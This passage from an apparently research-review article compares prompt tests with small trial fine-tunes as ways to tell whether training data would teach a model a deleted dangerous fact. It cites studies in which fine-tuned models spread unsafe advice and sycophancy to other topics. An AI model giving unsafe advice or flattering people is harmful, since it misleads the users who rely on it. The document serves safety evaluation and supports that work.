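If all the data fit in the prompt and the model keeps them available, fine-tuning on the same data can beat prompting by at most the prompt's decoding loss. So if fine-tuning beats prompting by 2 bits, the prompted model must have failed to use at least 2 bits of the information available to it. This limit doesn't apply to the comparison in *Connecting the Dots*, because the fine-tuned models had thousands of documents that the prompts left out.

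When Chlon and Huang applied this to GPT-2 and passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They attribute the difference to prior repair that the prompted model didn't achieve, which probably means that fine-tuning helped GPT-2 adapt to this kind of text in general. A large gain can therefore come from something other than knowledge of a hidden variable.

They also devised a statistical test that compares the two methods on new questions until one is clearly ahead. In 64,000 simulated runs with GPT-2, it picked the better method 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times. But the test needs a model that has already been trained, so it can't replace an in-context test. In some cases, their theory can identify the better method from measurements of only one, but the developer must know exactly how much information the data contain about the answers, which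 is rare.

The experiments measure how well a model predicts things such as the next passage or the pressure on a wing. The mathematics would also apply to reflection questions like "What city is City 50337?", where the gain would measure how well the model knows the hidden variable.

### The case for prompt tests

A prompt test takes little compute, and the developer can quickly repeat it with other documents, questions or layouts. The developer can also let the model reason in writing. This makes the test a worse imitation of a model that has to answer immediately, but a better way to check whether the documents contain enough evidence to infer the hidden variable. Whether they do may matter more to someone trying to remove a dangerous fact, since a later model might recall the documents and reason about them.

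Prompts also make it easy to find which documents matter. Chlon and Huang remove part of a prompt, run the model again and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. In a test on factual claims, this approach distinguished passages that supported a claim from passages with too little evidence, scoring 0.91 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A developer could use the same method to find the documents that still reveal a deleted fact. But if many documents contain the same hint, removing one might not change the probability.

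With a large dataset, the harder problem is getting the hints into the prompt. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a hint. A random sample of 200 documents would then contain no hints 82% of the time, and two or more only about 2% of the time. The prompted model would fail even if it could easily have combined the hints. The developer would have to search for relevant documents first, which is possible only if someone has already thought of the dangerous fact.

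Adding more documents can also make the result worse. Chlon and Huang tested a network that predicts the shape of an object from points on its surface. Its predictions at a particular feature improved greatly with one group of points that included the feature, but got worse with eight groups that missed it. This network is very different from a language model, but language models can also do worse with long prompts.

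### The case for small trial fine-tunes

In a trial fine-tune, a developer trains a copy of the model on part of the data, or trains a smaller model, and then asks it about the hidden fact with no documents in the prompt. This takes more compute than a prompt test, but the model learns through changes to its weights, as it will in the real training run. The trial can therefore reveal facts that models learn from training but not from a prompt.

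Ye and colleagues provide some support for using smaller models. They found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned five other models with up to 14 billion. For 72% of the datasets, the targeted behavior also became more common in all five. That share was 84% among datasets whose effects all three GPT-5.6 versions had predicted correctly, but only 53% among those whose effects none had. Trials on small models may therefore be less reliable for the effects that are hardest to predict by reading the data. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, so one trial isn't always enough.

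Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show how to get more out of a trial. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about it and about other topics. The two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe advice on the training topic 50% of the time will do so on the other topic about 31% of the time. At 84% on the training topic, the prediction is about 58%.

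For each pair of topics, different models and training settings fell close to the same line. When the researchers fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's results, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Some predictions would still have been poor. For one pair of topics, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B but between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

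The slope also depended on which layers were trained. Unsafe advice spread less to other topics when training updated only the last three layers. A trial that trains only part of the network to save compute could therefore underestimate the effects of full training.

According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a behavior generalizes less broadly when the system prompt used in training is further from the model's usual persona. A trial should therefore use the same system prompt as the real training run.

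Other methods predict how well training will work overall. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines features of the dataset with measurements from the first 100 training steps to predict a model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On 370 new runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true score. A developer could use these predictions to cancel unpromising runs, but learning one dangerous fact might not visibly change a model's MMLU score.

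A short trial also has limits that no prediction method can remove. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) divides the prediction error into a part that stays however long the trial runs and a part that shrinks with more training. Luo, Wang and Tang argue that the second part eventually shrinks no faster than a power of the number of steps. If it falls as the inverse square root, for example, halving it takes four times as many steps. Their theory concerns performance scores, but trials of hidden facts could have a similar problem. In Parity Learning, the early training signal for each variable can be very weak, so a trial that stops too soon might show no learning.

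Language models can also forecast the rest of a training run from its start. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted how far the loss, also a measure of prediction quality, would fall. Details about the run made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly more accurate but Claude Opus 5 less accurate, mainly because Claude Opus 5 greatly overestimated how much repeated passes over the data would lower the loss.

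### What each result justifies

If the prompted model finds the hidden fact and does worse without the documents, then the documents contain enough evidence for a model with that background knowledge to infer the fact. The developer can conclude that the deletion was incomplete and look for the documents responsible. Without the comparison, the model might have guessed the fact or known it from pretraining. The result doesn't show that training would teach the fact, because a fine-tuned model may be unable to state something it could easily infer from a prompt.

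If the prompted model fails, the developer can conclude only that this model didn't find the fact from these documents, with this layout and this much reasoning. The failure is more informative if the prompt contained enough evidence and the same model finds facts that the developer has hidden in similar documents. But Parity Learning shows that training can succeed even when a prompt with ample evidence fails.

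A trial fine-tune that teaches the fact is strong evidence that the full run could teach it too, especially if repeated trials give the same result. A failed trial is weaker evidence that the full run could not, because the model may have needed more data or training, or the developer may have asked the wrong question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a small model that trained on sentences stating the capitals of places. When prompted with slightly different wording, it produced only 2.4% of the capitals. Changing the model's internal state during training on the same sentences raised this to 94.3%. A developer should therefore ask about the fact in several ways, including questions that require the model to use it without naming it.

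A developer who can run only a few trials could still include some datasets that the prompt test does not flag. In the screening example, testing only the flagged datasets would leave all 12 misses undetected. Adding 20 of the 82 unflagged datasets, chosen at random, would give a 97% chance of including at least one that teaches the fact. If the trials were reliable, they would also let the developer estimate how many of the other unflagged datasets are dangerous.
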